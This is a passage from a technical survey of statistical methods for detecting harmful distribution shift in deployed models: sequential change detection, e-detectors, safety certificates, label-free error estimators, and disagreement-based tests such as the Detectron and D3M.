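When a user has no trustworthy source risk and no obvious ceiling, a monitor can compare the model with its own past, as in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023). It computes one confidence sequence for the risk forward from the first case and another backward from the latest. If the risk has changed, the two sequences settle around different values, and the monitor raises an alarm once they no longer overlap. To detect only harmful changes, it raises an alarm only when the lower bound of the backward sequence exceeds the upper bound of the forward one.

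If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. The bound on the expected delay doesn't grow when the change comes later, as long as there are enough earlier cases to estimate the old risk. If the monitor uses only the forward sequence, the lifetime false alarm rate is at most α, but the delay grows roughly with the square root of the length of the history. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a later version that starts a new confidence sequence at every step and raises an alarm when no single value lies in all of them. This raises the guaranteed average run length to 1/α.

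Like the conformal martingales, these methods can miss a model that was already bad on its first day. The harmful-shift version also treats any rise in risk as harmful, however small. An e-detector with a risk ceiling avoids both problems and seems the better choice whenever someone can state that ceiling.

### A weaker promise about false alarms

Early false alarms can still be common when the average run length is long. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes a monitor for patients who have had a heart attack. At one threshold, its average run length is 180 measurements, but the chance of a false alarm within the first 60 is 28%, because run lengths approximately follow an exponential distribution. Among patients who survived, 39% had an alarm within 60 measurements. The paper attributes the excess to real but smaller changes in the survivors'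 potassium.

*Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows that repeating an ordinary test at level α gives an average run length of at least 1/(2α) + 1/2, however the successive p-values depend on one another. For a daily 5% test, this bound is 10.5 days. A monitor with a finite average run length is certain to eventually raise a false alarm, whereas under a lifetime false alarm rate of 5%, at least 95% of monitors on healthy models never raise one.

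*A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) mentions the compromise of limiting the probability of a false alarm within any period of fixed length. E-detectors come close to this, because the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A, where A is the threshold. If the assistant handles 100,000 interactions a year, a threshold of two million keeps the chance of a false alarm in the first year to at most 5%. The delay rises only from 174 interactions to 274, since it depends on the logarithm of the threshold.

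A lifetime guarantee is also possible if the gambler divides a single dollar among all future games, with less for later ones, instead of using a dollar for every game. Shin and colleagues point out that the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, propose shares proportional to 1/(s × (ln(es))²) for the game that starts at case s. They also show that without a fixed limit, a lifetime guarantee makes the mean delay infinite, because a stream that has changed can look like an unchanged stream with the new risk, on which the monitor must usually never raise an alarm.

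The next table compares the methods on the jump from 1% to 10%. The calculation for the detectors uses the best bet and counts only the game that starts at the jump. The other games add to the total, so real delays would usually be somewhat shorter. A user who didn't know the size of the jump would need to mix several bets and wait a little longer.

| Method | Promise about false alarms | Delay after 10,000 good interactions | Delay after a million |
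|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the running risk | 5% over the lifetime | 3,800 | 290,000 |
| Betting on the current risk, bets from all past cases | 5% over the lifetime | 3,600 | 290,000 |
| Betting on the current risk, bets from the last 200 cases | 5% over the lifetime | 180 | 670 |
| E-detector with shrinking shares | 5% over the lifetime | 330 | 430 |
| E-detector with equal stakes | average run length of 10,000 | 174 | 174 |

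Most of the delay in the first two rows comes from the weight of old data, and little of it comes from the lifetime guarantee. When a false alarm would shut down a valuable service, a lifetime guarantee is worth a few hundred extra interactions of delay. If an alarm only prompts an audit and staff then restart the monitor, average run length is the more natural measure, because a lifetime guarantee would start over at each restart.

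These delays count labelled interactions. If people label one in 100, a delay of 174 labels means about 1,740 harmful interactions before the alarm.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

A written safety argument sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For that purpose, the null hypothesis should be that the risk is above the limit, so that rejecting it supports the claim of safety. Timans and colleagues describe the matching game, in which the gambler profits from good outputs:

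W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t (c − z_t)).

If the risk is above the ceiling c and stays constant, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the chance of wrongly certifying a bad model is therefore at most 5%, however often the developer checks. The absence of an alarm from an ordinary monitor does not provide this kind of guarantee.

With a ceiling of 3% and bets chosen for a true risk of 1%, each harmless output multiplies the wealth by 1.021 and each harmful one divides it by three. The wealth reaches 20 after 147 harmless outputs in a row, and each harmful output adds about 54 to the number required. A model with a risk of 1% needs about 325 labelled outputs on average. A model with a risk of 2.5%, which is also below the ceiling, would need about 6,600 even with the best bet. The developer therefore needs a representative labelled sample and a risk well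 below the ceiling, and much larger samples if the harm is rare.

The reversed test also changes the incentives, because a company that labels fewer outputs fails to obtain a certificate. With an ordinary monitor, that company would see fewer alarms and its record would look better.

Such a certificate extends to future cases only if the distribution stays fixed. If the risk varies, rejecting the claim that it was always above 3% shows only that it was lower at some point. An upper confidence bound on the running risk can instead certify the average so far. But in the example, this average would stay below 3% for 2,860 interactions after the jump, so a certificate could be correct while the assistant was failing one time in ten.

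A developer can combine a certificate with an ordinary monitor. The certificate supports the claim that the risk was acceptable during a stated period, and a power calculation shows how strongly the absence of an alarm after that period counts against a harmful shift. By a rough calculation, the e-detector with a threshold of 10,000 will detect a jump to 10% within about 360 labelled interactions 95% of the time. If it has raised no alarm, such a jump probably didn't happen more than 360 labels ago. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence against a rise to 4%, which takes about 5,900 labels to detect on average even with the best bet. The developer should therefore state in the safety argument which rises the monitor would catch, how quickly, and how much harm could occur before then.

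An alarm immediately weakens the safety argument, but how much depends on the test's guarantee. If the test has a lifetime false alarm rate of 5%, an alarm is strong evidence of harm. If the test has an average run length of 10,000, an alarm after 9,000 interactions could easily be false, and staff should check it on newly labelled cases. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists recalibration, human review and suspension of a feature among the possible responses, and adds that guarantees from before the change may have to be suspended and rebuilt on data from the new conditions. The safety argument can then no longer use the old certificate to justify continued use, and the developer has to collect new labels before claiming again that the risk is within the limit.

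## Standing in for missing labels with error estimates

Every alarm discussed so far needs true labels for at least some deployment cases. When no labels arrive in time, a monitor has only the inputs and the model's outputs, which are computed from the inputs. Such a monitor can guarantee little by itself, as a short argument shows.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

In the earlier example of two overlapping clusters, class 1 makes up 25% of source cases, the source risk is 12.7% and the limit is 17.7%. Suppose half of the inputs in deployment come from each cluster. If this is a label shift, the model's risk is 19.3%, as calculated earlier, and the shift is harmful. If it is a covariate shift, each input has the same chance of belonging to class 1 as before, so the risk is 15.4% and the shift is benign.

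The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so a label-free test must behave the same way in both:

P(alarm under the label shift) = P(alarm under the covariate shift) ≤ δ.

With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test has at most 5% power against the harmful shift. An alarm that went off at random in one deployment out of 20 would do as well. Collecting more inputs doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the input distribution, which is the same whether or not the harmful shift has occurred.

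*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a pair of this kind to illustrate a general result. Labelled source data and deployment inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between inputs and labels. Label shift is one such assumption, and covariate shift is another if the deployment inputs stay within the region that the source data cover. A user who knows which shift has occurred can estimate the risk by reweighting labelled source cases. But in the example the estimated risk is 15.4% under one assumption and 19.3% under the other, and the user can't tell from the inputs which is right.

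The limit is even stricter without any assumptions, because the model's outputs could all be correct on any stream of inputs. A test that keeps its false alarm rate below δ in every possible case must therefore keep the chance of an alarm below δ on every stream, however unusual the inputs. For this reason, Cao holds that an input shift alone can never justify an alarm.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers the same difficulty in detectors that flag individual unusual inputs by a score. A rise in high scores may mean that ordinary inputs have drifted, or that outliers resembling the most unusual ordinary inputs have arrived. Suppose the detector may flag at most 10% of ordinary inputs, and such outliers might make up 10% of the stream. About 19% of all inputs then score above the old threshold, whichever explanation is true. If ordinary inputs have drifted,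 the detector may flag only 10% of the stream. It cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must keep to that limit in both, and it catches at most 10/19 of any outliers, or 53%.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for classifiers that return a set of candidate labels. A label-free rule that must cover every class in both worlds has to return needlessly large sets in one of them. Returning every label would always be safe, but the sets would be useless.

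Label-free estimates can still be accurate. Garg and colleagues' method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error rate. It then estimates the new error rate as the share of deployment cases below the same threshold. Across many image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method has to fail on some shifts, so its accuracy on a benchmark depends on which shifts the benchmark contains.

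### Flagging likely errors

Amoukou and colleagues build a sequential test on a related idea. They first train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the deployed model's loss from the input, using labelled source data that the deployed model did not train on. Predicting losses can be easier than the original task. If the deployed model is accurate except on a few kinds of case, the estimator only has to recognise those kinds.

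The simplest monitor would run Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on estimated losses instead of true ones. Every error in the size of the estimates would carry over into this plug-in monitor. Amoukou and colleagues' method requires only that the estimator mostly rank high-loss cases above low-loss ones. They choose two thresholds, q for the true loss z and q̂ for the estimated loss, and flag a case if its estimated loss exceeds q̂.

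To choose the thresholds, they try a grid of pairs on labelled source data that the estimator has not seen. For each pair, they compute the selector power, which is the share of high-loss cases that are flagged, and the false discovery proportion, which is the share of flagged cases whose true loss is low. They choose the pair with the highest selector power among those with a false discovery proportion below 0.2.

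Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 source cases. The estimator flags 80 cases, of which 65 are errors and 15 are not, so its selector power is 65% and its false discovery proportion is 19%. In deployment nobody knows which flags are false, but the monitor can still count flags. If it counts 200 per 1,000 cases and at most 15 of them are false, as on the source data, then at least 185 are real errors. A tolerance of five percentage points above the source error rate sets the limit at 150 errors per 1,000, so the monitor should raise an alarm.

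The calculation depends on the assumption about false flags. In symbols, let P₀ be the source distribution, P_k the distribution at step k, and S = 1 if a case gets a flag. Then for every t ≥ 1,

(1/t) Σ P_k(S = 1, z ≤ q) ≤ P₀(S = 1, z ≤ q), summing over k from 1 to t.

The running share of false flags, meaning cases flagged despite a low loss, must never rise above its source level. If this holds, subtracting an upper bound on the source share of false flags from a confidence sequence for the share of flagged cases gives a valid lower bound on the running share of high-loss cases. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the source share of high-loss cases by more than the tolerance.

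The assumption requires more than a stable false discovery proportion. If flags double from 80 to 160 per 1,000 and 19% of them are still false, false flags also double, from about 15 to 30 per 1,000. This violates the assumption even though each flag is as likely to be correct as before.

This test is also insensitive. Sampling error aside, it raises an alarm in the example only above 165 flags per 1,000, because it compares detected errors in deployment with all errors at source, including the 35 that the estimator missed. Amoukou and colleagues therefore propose a more sensitive version that compares detected errors in both settings and raises an alarm above 130 flags.

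The sensitive version has a weaker guarantee than the change of threshold suggests. Its lower bound subtracts the 15 false flags at source, and its limit includes the 65 true ones. These add up to the 80 source flags, so the test checks whether the share of flagged cases has risen by more than the tolerance, and it uses the source labels only to choose the thresholds. Its guarantee covers the share of cases that are both flagged and high-loss. If the estimator catches more of an unchanged number of errors in deployment, that share rises and the test can raise an alarm even though the model is no worse.

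### Results with error estimators

Amoukou and colleagues first checked the flags on four tabular datasets covering house prices, bike rentals, credit risk and a health survey. To create models with weak spots, they removed most of the training cases on one side of a feature's median, or all cases in one category. They then gradually reintroduced the removed cases in simulated deployment.

An estimator that is poor by ordinary standards can still be good enough to sort cases into two groups. The estimators' R², the share of the variation in losses that they explained, was always below 0.3. Yet some thresholds kept the false discovery proportion below 0.2 on the source data. In deployment the proportion almost always stayed below 0.25, though it reached 0.4 in some cases. Selector power ranged from 0.4 with the least accurate estimators to 0.9 with the most accurate, and was similar before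 and after the shift.

The set-up favours the estimator, however. The researchers describe thinning only the training data, so the estimator would still have had labelled examples of the returning cases to learn from. The same is true of their experiment on celebrity photographs, where the shift was a growing share of blond men, on whom the classifier did badly. The estimator would face a harder test if the shift involved a kind of case that nobody had labelled.

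The main experiments used the sensitive version with a tolerance of zero. The researchers counted a shift as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when run on the true losses. Averaged over the four tabular datasets, the flag-based monitor caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The plug-in monitor caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

The monitors differ less than that comparison suggests, because each had its own standard of harm. Of 7,273 simulated shifts, 2,971 were harmful by the flag-based standard and only 1,218 by the standard based on mean loss. When fewer shifts count as harmful, a larger share of alarms will be false, even if the monitor raises alarms on the same fraction of benign shifts. If the averages held for all the shifts pooled, the flag-based monitor would have raised an alarm on about 7% of its benign shifts and the plug-in monitor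 on about 9%.

A second set of experiments used natural shifts in US census data. The researchers trained one income classifier per state on data from 2014 and ran it on the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. The results favour flags much more clearly:

| Monitor | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false | Average delay after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-based, sensitive version | 48% | 1.9% | about 430 cases |
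| Plug-in | 1% | 19% | about 1,650 cases |

Even so, the better monitor missed half of the harmful shifts. The less sensitive test, whose guarantee concerns the share of all high-loss cases, had an even lower share of false alarms on the census data (0.4%) but far less power, and it detected nothing on the house-price data.

Amoukou and colleagues also checked their assumption against the true labels. It held in about half of the shifts. In the other half, the excess of false flags was small, often less than one percentage point. They argue that this hardly matters in practice, which would usually be true with a tolerance of five points. But they used a tolerance of zero, so a persistent excess of even half a point can eventually cause a false alarm, because the margin for sampling error keeps shrinking. They also measured the excess only at the end of each stream, although the assumption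 has to hold at every step.

### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to deployed models that update their own parameters on each batch of unlabelled inputs, for instance by making their predictions more confident. This adaptation often preserves accuracy under a shift, but it can also leave a model that gives the same answer to every input. The monitor has to compare the running risk of the whole series of adapted models with the source risk of the original model.

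Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty as a proxy for the loss, measured as one minus the probability the model assigns to its top answer. This requires no second model, and the probabilities don't need to be accurate, but wrong answers do need to be more uncertain than right ones on the whole.

After each update, the monitor runs the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source cases and picks a new threshold λ_k that best separates right from wrong answers. It measures this with the F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of errors flagged, FP the number of correct answers flagged and FN the number of errors missed. A fixed threshold would soon become useless, because a method that makes predictions more confident will push most cases below it. Recalibrating corrects for changes in the model but not for changes in the data, because the labels all come from the source.

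With the 0–1 loss, the lower bound takes three steps. Let G_k be the share of cases flagged at step k, F_k the share of false flags and M_k the share of missed errors. Flagged errors make up G_k − F_k of all cases, and adding the missed errors gives the risk:

R_k = G_k − F_k + M_k.

Writing bars for averages over the first t steps,

R̄_t = Ḡ_t − F̄_t + M̄_t.

The monitor observes only Ḡ_t. Schirmer and colleagues assume that

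F̄_t ≤ F₀ + M̄_t for every t ≥ 1,

where F₀ is the share of false flags at source. Substituting this gives

R̄_t ≥ Ḡ_t − F₀.

The bound has the same form as in Amoukou and colleagues' less sensitive test, but the assumption differs. Amoukou and colleagues discard the missed errors and require F̄_t ≤ F₀, while Schirmer and colleagues let missed errors offset extra false flags. If false flags rise from 15 to 40 per 1,000 while the monitor misses 35 errors, the older assumption fails but the newer one holds, because 40 is less than 15 + 35.

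For the 0–1 loss, the last two formulas show that the assumption holds exactly when the lower bound is correct. This makes it the weakest assumption that guarantees the bound, but it also means that a user needs an independent reason to believe the bound.

For losses between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, the method calls a loss high if it exceeds a threshold τ. By Markov's inequality, the expected loss is at least τ times the probability of a high loss, so the bound becomes τ(Ḡ_t − F₀). This bound can never exceed τ, however bad the model gets. To recover some power, Schirmer and colleagues also offer a test on the share of high-loss cases.

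### Results with model uncertainty

The main experiments tracked the error rate with a tolerance of five points and a permitted false alarm rate of 20%. Four adaptation methods ran on four streams of images: ordinary photographs, the same photographs with heavy noise, yearbook portraits from decades after the training data, and satellite images from later years. The monitor raised no alarm on the ordinary photographs. It also raised none on the satellite images, where the risk rose but stayed within the limit. It raised an alarm on the portraits and the noisy photographs, where the risk exceeded the limit. On the noisy photographs, it needed fewer than 25 batches of 32 images with every method. When the noise increased gradually, the label-free bound stayed close to the bound computed from true labels.

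The plug-in monitor, which averages the uncertainties directly, worked worse. It raised a false alarm on ordinary photographs with one adaptation method and missed the harm on the portraits with every method. Amoukou and colleagues' bound also did badly, and their assumption failed in nearly every setting. These results are little evidence about their full method, though, because Schirmer and colleagues used uncertainty instead of a trained error estimator and tested it on changing models, which it was not designed for.

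The monitor also detected the failure when the researchers made one adaptation method take steps so large that the model collapsed, soon assigning every image to the same class. Recalibration probably explains why a monitor based on the model's own confidence still worked. A collapsed model is also wrong on nearly all the labelled source cases, so the best threshold flags nearly everything.

The method failed in two settings. When the model did not adapt, and the threshold therefore stayed fixed, heavy noise violated the assumption for the whole stream. The alarm was still right because the true risk was far above the limit, but the bound overstated the risk, which can produce a false alarm on a milder shift. When only the model's last layer adapted, the uncertainties of different cases became too similar to separate, and the monitor missed severe shifts. Replacing uncertainty with the distance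 to the nearest class prototype (a typical point for each class in the model's internal representation) fixed this, but the researchers could see the problem only because they had the labels.

### Confident errors and harmless doubt

In the example with 1,000 source cases, suppose a fifth of deployment cases are of a new kind, such as patients with a new infection whose early records look like those of a mild cold. The model confidently predicts that these patients will survive but is wrong about half of them, and the error estimator flags none. The 800 familiar cases produce errors and flags at the same rates as before, giving 80 errors and 64 flags. Errors now total 180, well above the limit of 150, but flags have fallen from 80 to 64, so neither monitor will ever raise an alarm.

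This shift violates neither assumption, because false flags have fallen from 15 to 12 per 1,000 and missed errors can only make the weaker assumption easier to satisfy. Both assumptions protect against false alarms. Detecting harm also requires the proxy to keep catching errors in deployment, and neither paper's theorem guarantees this.

The assumptions fail when many cases look strange but the model still gets them right. Suppose instead that all 200 new cases are flagged and the model makes no errors on them. The true error count is 80 per 1,000, lower than before. The monitor counts 264 flags, subtracts 15 and gets a lower bound of 249 errors. False flags have risen to 212, far more than either assumption allows, so a false alarm is almost certain.

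If the model had been wrong about all 200, the inputs and flags would have been identical and the alarm would have been correct. An error estimator therefore does not remove the two-worlds problem. Treating flagged cases as errors means assuming in advance which of the two worlds is the real one.

### What could justify the assumption beforehand

The assumptions concern labels that the monitor will not see, so evidence for them has to come from shifts whose labels are already known. A hospital group could train the model and the estimator at some hospitals, run the monitor on old records from the others, and compute F₀ + M̄_t − F̄_t at every step. The condition holds wherever this number is not negative. The estimator's training data must also exclude the other hospitals, or the test will be as favourable as the experiments with returning subgroups. The group could use the same records to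 measure how often the monitor catches real harm.

If such a record shows that the condition held in all of 20 past shifts, and the next shift is like a random draw from the same population, the condition's chance of failing could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Adding this to a nominal false alarm rate of 5% gives a false alarm rate of up to 19%. The 19% figure has no basis for a shift unlike any in the record, such as a new disease.

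Checking the inputs can help reveal when the proxy is unreliable. If many new cases fall outside the region that the source data cover, the proxy's past performance is a poor guide, and the user should trust neither an alarm nor its absence. But inputs that stay within that region don't show that the proxy is reliable, because a pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) also points out.

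Labels from the new setting are much stronger evidence than error estimates. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) use confidence scores to estimate how often a classifier is right on a user's unlabelled data. They reverse the null hypothesis, so rejecting it certifies the model as suitable. In almost 29,000 experiments on satellite images, the filter never approved a model whose accuracy had dropped by more than three points. But they state that no guarantee about false approvals is possible unless the calibration error on the new data is known.

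Their remedy is to label a small sample of the user's data and use it to correct the margin. If the filter overstates accuracy by two points on the test data and by nine on the user's data, a margin of five points becomes 5 + 2 − 9 = −2. To pass, the model's estimated accuracy must then be at least two points higher on the user's data than on the test data. They did not apply this correction in the main experiments, so the good results depend on the filter's errors being small on those images.

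To check an alarm from a flag-based monitor, staff can label flagged cases only. In the example of harmless doubt, about 10 of 50 randomly chosen flagged cases would be errors, compared with about 41 at source, which would show that the alarm was false. To check for harm when there is no alarm, staff have to label unflagged cases. In the example of confident errors, 200 randomly chosen unflagged cases would contain about 27 errors, compared with the 8 expected at source.

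Like a certificate, an audit of this kind is valid only until the next shift. A user who can repeat it regularly no longer needs the assumption, because a small but steady supply of labels for randomly chosen examples is enough for the correction that Zhang and colleagues use.

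## Learned tests based on disagreement between models

An error estimator learns from labelled mistakes, so it is of little use on kinds of input that nobody has labelled. Tests based on disagreement try to cover those inputs by training alternative models that fit the labelled source data about as well as the deployed model but give different predictions on the new inputs. If such a model is easy to find, the source data don't determine the correct predictions for the new inputs.

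Suppose the patients over 80 in the source data are exactly the ones with failing kidneys, and most of them die. A model could learn to predict death from age or from kidney function, and both rules would fit the records equally well. If a new hospital admits many patients over 80 with healthy kidneys, the two rules give opposite predictions for them. One rule must be wrong about each of these patients, but the source data can't show which rule is better.

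### The root in PQ learning

The approach comes from PQ learning, a theory that Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020. P and Q are the source and deployment distributions. A PQ learner receives labelled source cases and unlabelled deployment cases, and returns a classifier that may decline to answer. The share of source cases the classifier declines plus the share of deployment cases it answers wrongly should be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the two distributions are.

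Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, first trains a classifier h. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with h on the source cases and disagrees with it on as many new cases as possible. From then on, Rejectron makes no prediction for any case on which the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining new cases until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share of them.

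This stopping rule limits the error because the models that Rejectron searches include the correct labelling rule. The theory assumes this, and also assumes that the correct rule has not changed and that the source labels contain no noise. Under these assumptions, the correct rule agrees with h on every source case. If h were still wrong on many of the new cases it answers, the correct rule would disagree with it there, and the search would have found a rival.

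By this reasoning, a lack of disagreement implies a low error rate. An alarm based on disagreement also requires that a model be wrong wherever another model disagrees with it. The reasoning doesn't show this, since the other model may be the one that is wrong.

### How the Detectron trains its rivals

Ginsberg and colleagues turned Rejectron into a practical test, the Detectron. Rejectron handles only two classes, needs a perfect optimiser and has no protection against overfitting. It also prioritises agreement on the source data by copying them until n examples become about n², so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would become 2.5 billion.

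The Detectron uses constrained disagreement classifiers, which come from the same class of models as the deployed model f and use the same training method. Each one trains on both the labelled source data and m unlabelled new cases. It should stay about as accurate as f on unseen source cases but disagree with f on as many of the new cases as possible.

With two classes, contradicting f just means flipping its answer. With more classes, one could try to maximise the ordinary loss on f's answer. But that loss grows without limit as the probability of the answer approaches zero, so training would be unstable. Ginsberg and colleagues minimise a disagreement cross-entropy instead. If there are N classes and the rival gives class c the probability g_c, this loss is

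−(1/(N − 1)) Σ ln g_c, summing over every class except f's answer.

The loss is lowest when the rival model splits its probability evenly among the classes f did not choose, leaving none for f's answer. Suppose there are three classes and f chooses the third. If the rival assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is 2.30. With 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the loss is 0.80. It reaches its minimum of ln 2, or about 0.69, with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

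The total training loss adds the ordinary loss on each source case to λ times the disagreement loss on each new case, with

λ = 1/(m + 1).

The weight λ = 1/(m + 1) ensures that a rival never gains by getting a source case wrong in order to contradict f on new cases. Suppose the rival scores one point for each source case it gets right and λ points for each of the m new cases on which it contradicts f. Contradicting f on all m new cases adds m/(m + 1) points, which is less than the one point lost by getting a single source case wrong. Because m determines λ, the user does not have to tune it.

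The argument is exact for counts of answers but only a guide for cross-entropy, because turning a barely right answer into a barely wrong one increases the loss very little. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore also stop training a rival if its accuracy on held-out source cases falls by more than five percentage points.

A single rival model may disagree with the original in only one way, so the Detectron trains up to five in turn, each on the new cases where all earlier rivals agreed with the original. The disagreement rate φ is the share of new cases where at least one rival disagrees with the original.

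### The comparison with fresh source data

A large network can learn to contradict f on almost any small set of cases by memorising them, so a high φ alone is weak evidence of shift. The Detectron therefore repeats the procedure, with the same settings, on m source cases held out from training. It does this 100 times with different samples to estimate how φ varies when there is no shift. The test raises an alarm if φ on the new cases exceeds the 95th percentile of those values.

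The user can run this calibration before deployment, but it may take 500 short training runs for each batch size. Training also has to stop early. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained the rivals for too long, φ approached 1 on both shifted and unshifted images, which made the comparison useless. They suggest stopping when the rivals disagree with f on about half of the fresh source cases.

The Detectron uses all the new cases both to train the rivals and to measure disagreement. Training on half and measuring on the other half would be cleaner, but with 20 cases it would leave only ten for the measurement. Memorising the cases inflates φ, but without a shift it does so equally on both sides of the comparison.

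A second version of the test uses entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For each case, the test averages the probabilities from f and all its rivals and computes the entropy of the average. It then compares the entropies of new and source cases with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

### Power with ten to fifty cases

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts. The first was from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected by imitating the original process, and accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The second used Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images, where the accuracy of a model trained on images from three hospitals fell from 93% to 81% at another hospital. In the third, a model trained to predict heart disease from patient records in Cleveland and Hungary was applied to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, and its AUROC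 fell from 0.88 to 0.70.

The table gives the power with batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The researchers drew 100 batches of each size. An ordinary ensemble consists of copies of the model that are trained from different random starts and not trained to disagree. The domain classifier learns to tell source cases from new ones on half of the data and is tested on the other half.

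| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
| Detectron, disagreement rate | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% | 13%, 32%, 64% |
| Domain classifier | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% | 15%, 51%, 98% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, learned kernel | 24%, 10%, 5% | 42%, 62%, 69% | 9%, 12%, 27% |
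| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on model outputs | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |

The Detectron's advantage is largest for very small batches of tissue images. On the photographs, its results with 10 or 20 images can't be distinguished from the ordinary ensemble's, because the standard errors are about five percentage points. On the heart disease data, the domain classifier matches the Detectron at about 40 patients.

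### What a Detectron alarm proves

Although the paper's title refers to harmful covariate shift, its theorem concerns only a change in the inputs. Take a rival and count how often it disagrees with f on n unseen source cases and on n unseen new ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, either count is equally likely to be the larger. The probability of a tie is at least C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. Therefore

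P(more disagreements among the new cases) ≤ ½ × (1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ).

For n = 10, the limit is 41.2%. If the true probability is higher, the two distributions must differ. The proof doesn't use labels, so it doesn't imply that the risk has risen. The theorem also requires cases that the rival has not trained on, so the test's false alarm rate depends on the calibration rather than on the theorem.

That calibration limits alarms to 5% when there is no shift. Ginsberg and colleagues also state a broader null hypothesis, under which the new inputs may differ from the source data but stay within the region where the model generalises. The calibration does not limit the alarm rate under these benign shifts. Their power experiments could not show how often the Detectron raises an alarm on a benign shift, because all three shifts they tested harmed the model.

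On the tissue images, the error rate rose from 7% to 19%. With a tolerance of five points and a known source risk, the betting test would need about 150 labelled images to establish that the error rate exceeds 12%. The Detectron needed only ten unlabelled images because it shows that the inputs have changed, which is much easier to establish.

Ginsberg and colleagues' illustration of model complexity can show how high disagreement can occur with low error, and the reverse. The true boundary between two classes is a parabola, and the new cases lie outside the source region. If the model class contains more flexible curves, many of them fit the source data and then diverge, so rival models can contradict the deployed model even on nearby new cases. If the deployed model happens to follow the parabola, its error rate on those cases is zero despite the high disagreement.

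If the class contains only straight lines, the good models can agree on the new cases and all be wrong, so the test misses the harm. Ginsberg and colleagues call this limitation unavoidable, but add that such a simple model would often do badly on the source data too, so it is less likely to be deployed.

Disagreement carries some information about errors. On the photographs, as the ensemble grew, the model's accuracy rose on the images where no ensemble member disagreed with it, so the images with disagreement tended to be ones the model got wrong. Staff could label those images first to find mistakes.

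### Making the test sequential

The Detectron tests a single batch, so running it every week would accumulate false alarms. A user could make it sequential by scoring each batch 1 if it triggers an alarm and 0 otherwise, then applying the betting test to those scores with a ceiling of 5%. With the earlier bet of 2.1, the sequential test would raise an alarm after three batch alarms in a row, or 60 cases at 20 per batch.

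This requires separate batches, and without a shift each batch must have at most a 5% chance of an alarm, whatever happened before. The second condition is hard to guarantee because a threshold taken from 100 calibration runs is only an estimate, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 10%. A monitor that reuses the threshold repeats the same error every week. With 1,000 calibration runs, the upper bound falls to about 6.3%. The user could take that bound as the limit on each batch's alarm probability and add the 5% chance that the bound is wrong to the permitted false alarm rate.

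The result would still be a test for any shift, harmful or benign. Suppose a benign shift raises the chance of a batch alarm from 5% to 10%. A single test would usually miss it, but the sequential version would raise an alarm after about 300 batches on average. To test for harm, the ceiling on the batch alarm rate would have to be the highest rate that any benign shift can cause. In the example with flexible curves, that rate could be close to 100%.

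### D3M: disagreement without retraining

The Detectron needs access to the source data and has to train new models for every batch, which is awkward if the records are confidential or the model runs on a small device. Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) avoids both requirements. Nguyen and colleagues proposed it in the 2025 paper that contains the lemma on disagreement and error discussed earlier. D3M has three stages.

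In the training stage, a neural network learns to turn each input into features. A Bayesian last layer turns these features into a normal distribution of scores for each class, whereas an ordinary layer would give each class a single score. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability over these distributions.

In the calibration stage, the monitor takes m held-out source cases and draws K random sets of scores for each. It converts each set into probabilities and samples a class from them. The first class sampled for each case is the first simulated rival's prediction, the second class is the second rival's, and so on for all K rivals. The monitor records the highest disagreement rate between any rival and the deployed model, and repeats this for many samples of source cases.

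During deployment, the test does the same calculation on m new inputs and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate reaches, say, the 95th percentile of the stored values. This doesn't require retraining the model or keeping the training data.

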